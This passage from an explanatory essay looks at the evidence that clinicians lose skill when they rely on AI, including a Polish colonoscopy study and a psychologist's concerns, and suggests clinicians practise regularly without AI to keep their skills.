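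The best-known evidence that doctors can lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find polyps. They compared examinations the doctors did *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its original level. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this a 6% decline, which makes it sound smaller than it was.

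Nobody can be sure that AI caused the drop in adenoma detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the finding as a signal because it rests on a single before-and-after study. The study had no comparison group of centers that hadn't introduced AI, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they had practiced for years. They may have kept the skill but looked less carefully after getting used to prompts, which would be just as bad for the patient.

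Finding polyps on a screen is also different from working out why a child has a fever. Some evidence even suggests that AI use can build skill, since Penda's clinicians may have learned from their red alerts. Whether AI use builds or erodes skill may depend on whether the clinician thinks through the case before reading the AI's answer, but this is untested.

Van Zyl fears a similar loss among psychologists, who might stop forming their own hypotheses if AI offers a diagnosis too early. He also warns that AI-written notes can be longer yet leave out what happened between therapist and client. His concern about lost skill is plausible, but most of his evidence comes from outside psychology. It includes a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, though the survey can't show whether the AI use or the weaker thinking came first. He also cites an experiment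 in which people who had written essays with AI did worse once it was taken away. He takes this as evidence of lasting changes in the brain, which goes well beyond what the experiment can establish.

Loss of skill matters more when the clinician is the only check on the AI system. Suppose the system makes 25 serious errors in 1,000 cases and the clinician catches 60% of them, so 10 reach patients. If her catch rate fell by a fifth, to 48%, 13 would reach patients. In a clinic where a colleague catches half of what she misses, the same decline would raise the number only from 5 to 6.5. The colleague might also notice that her skill was declining, and could take over when the software was down.

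### Regular practice without AI

A clinician can try to keep her skills by working without AI at set times. She could use the monthly morning when she tests her paper folder, as long as she also writes down the likely diagnosis, the dangerous alternatives and her plan for each patient.

If the clinician doesn't consult the AI at all that morning, her patients could miss out on good advice. It is safer to consult it last, before the patient leaves, and note anything important it adds. If it keeps suggesting a test she left out, she can study when that test is needed. Writing down her diagnosis before opening the chatbot gives her a little of this practice with every patient.

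A clinician who works alone also needs to practice skills that her routine work doesn't require. She can calculate an emergency drug dose for a hypothetical child, or interpret an old ECG before reading its report. A therapist can write her own account of what is keeping a client's problem going before software summarizes the session.

No trial seems to have tested whether such practice preserves clinical skill. A clinician couldn't tell from her own results either. She would need about 820 cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the Polish study. At a dozen patients a month, one period would take more than five years.
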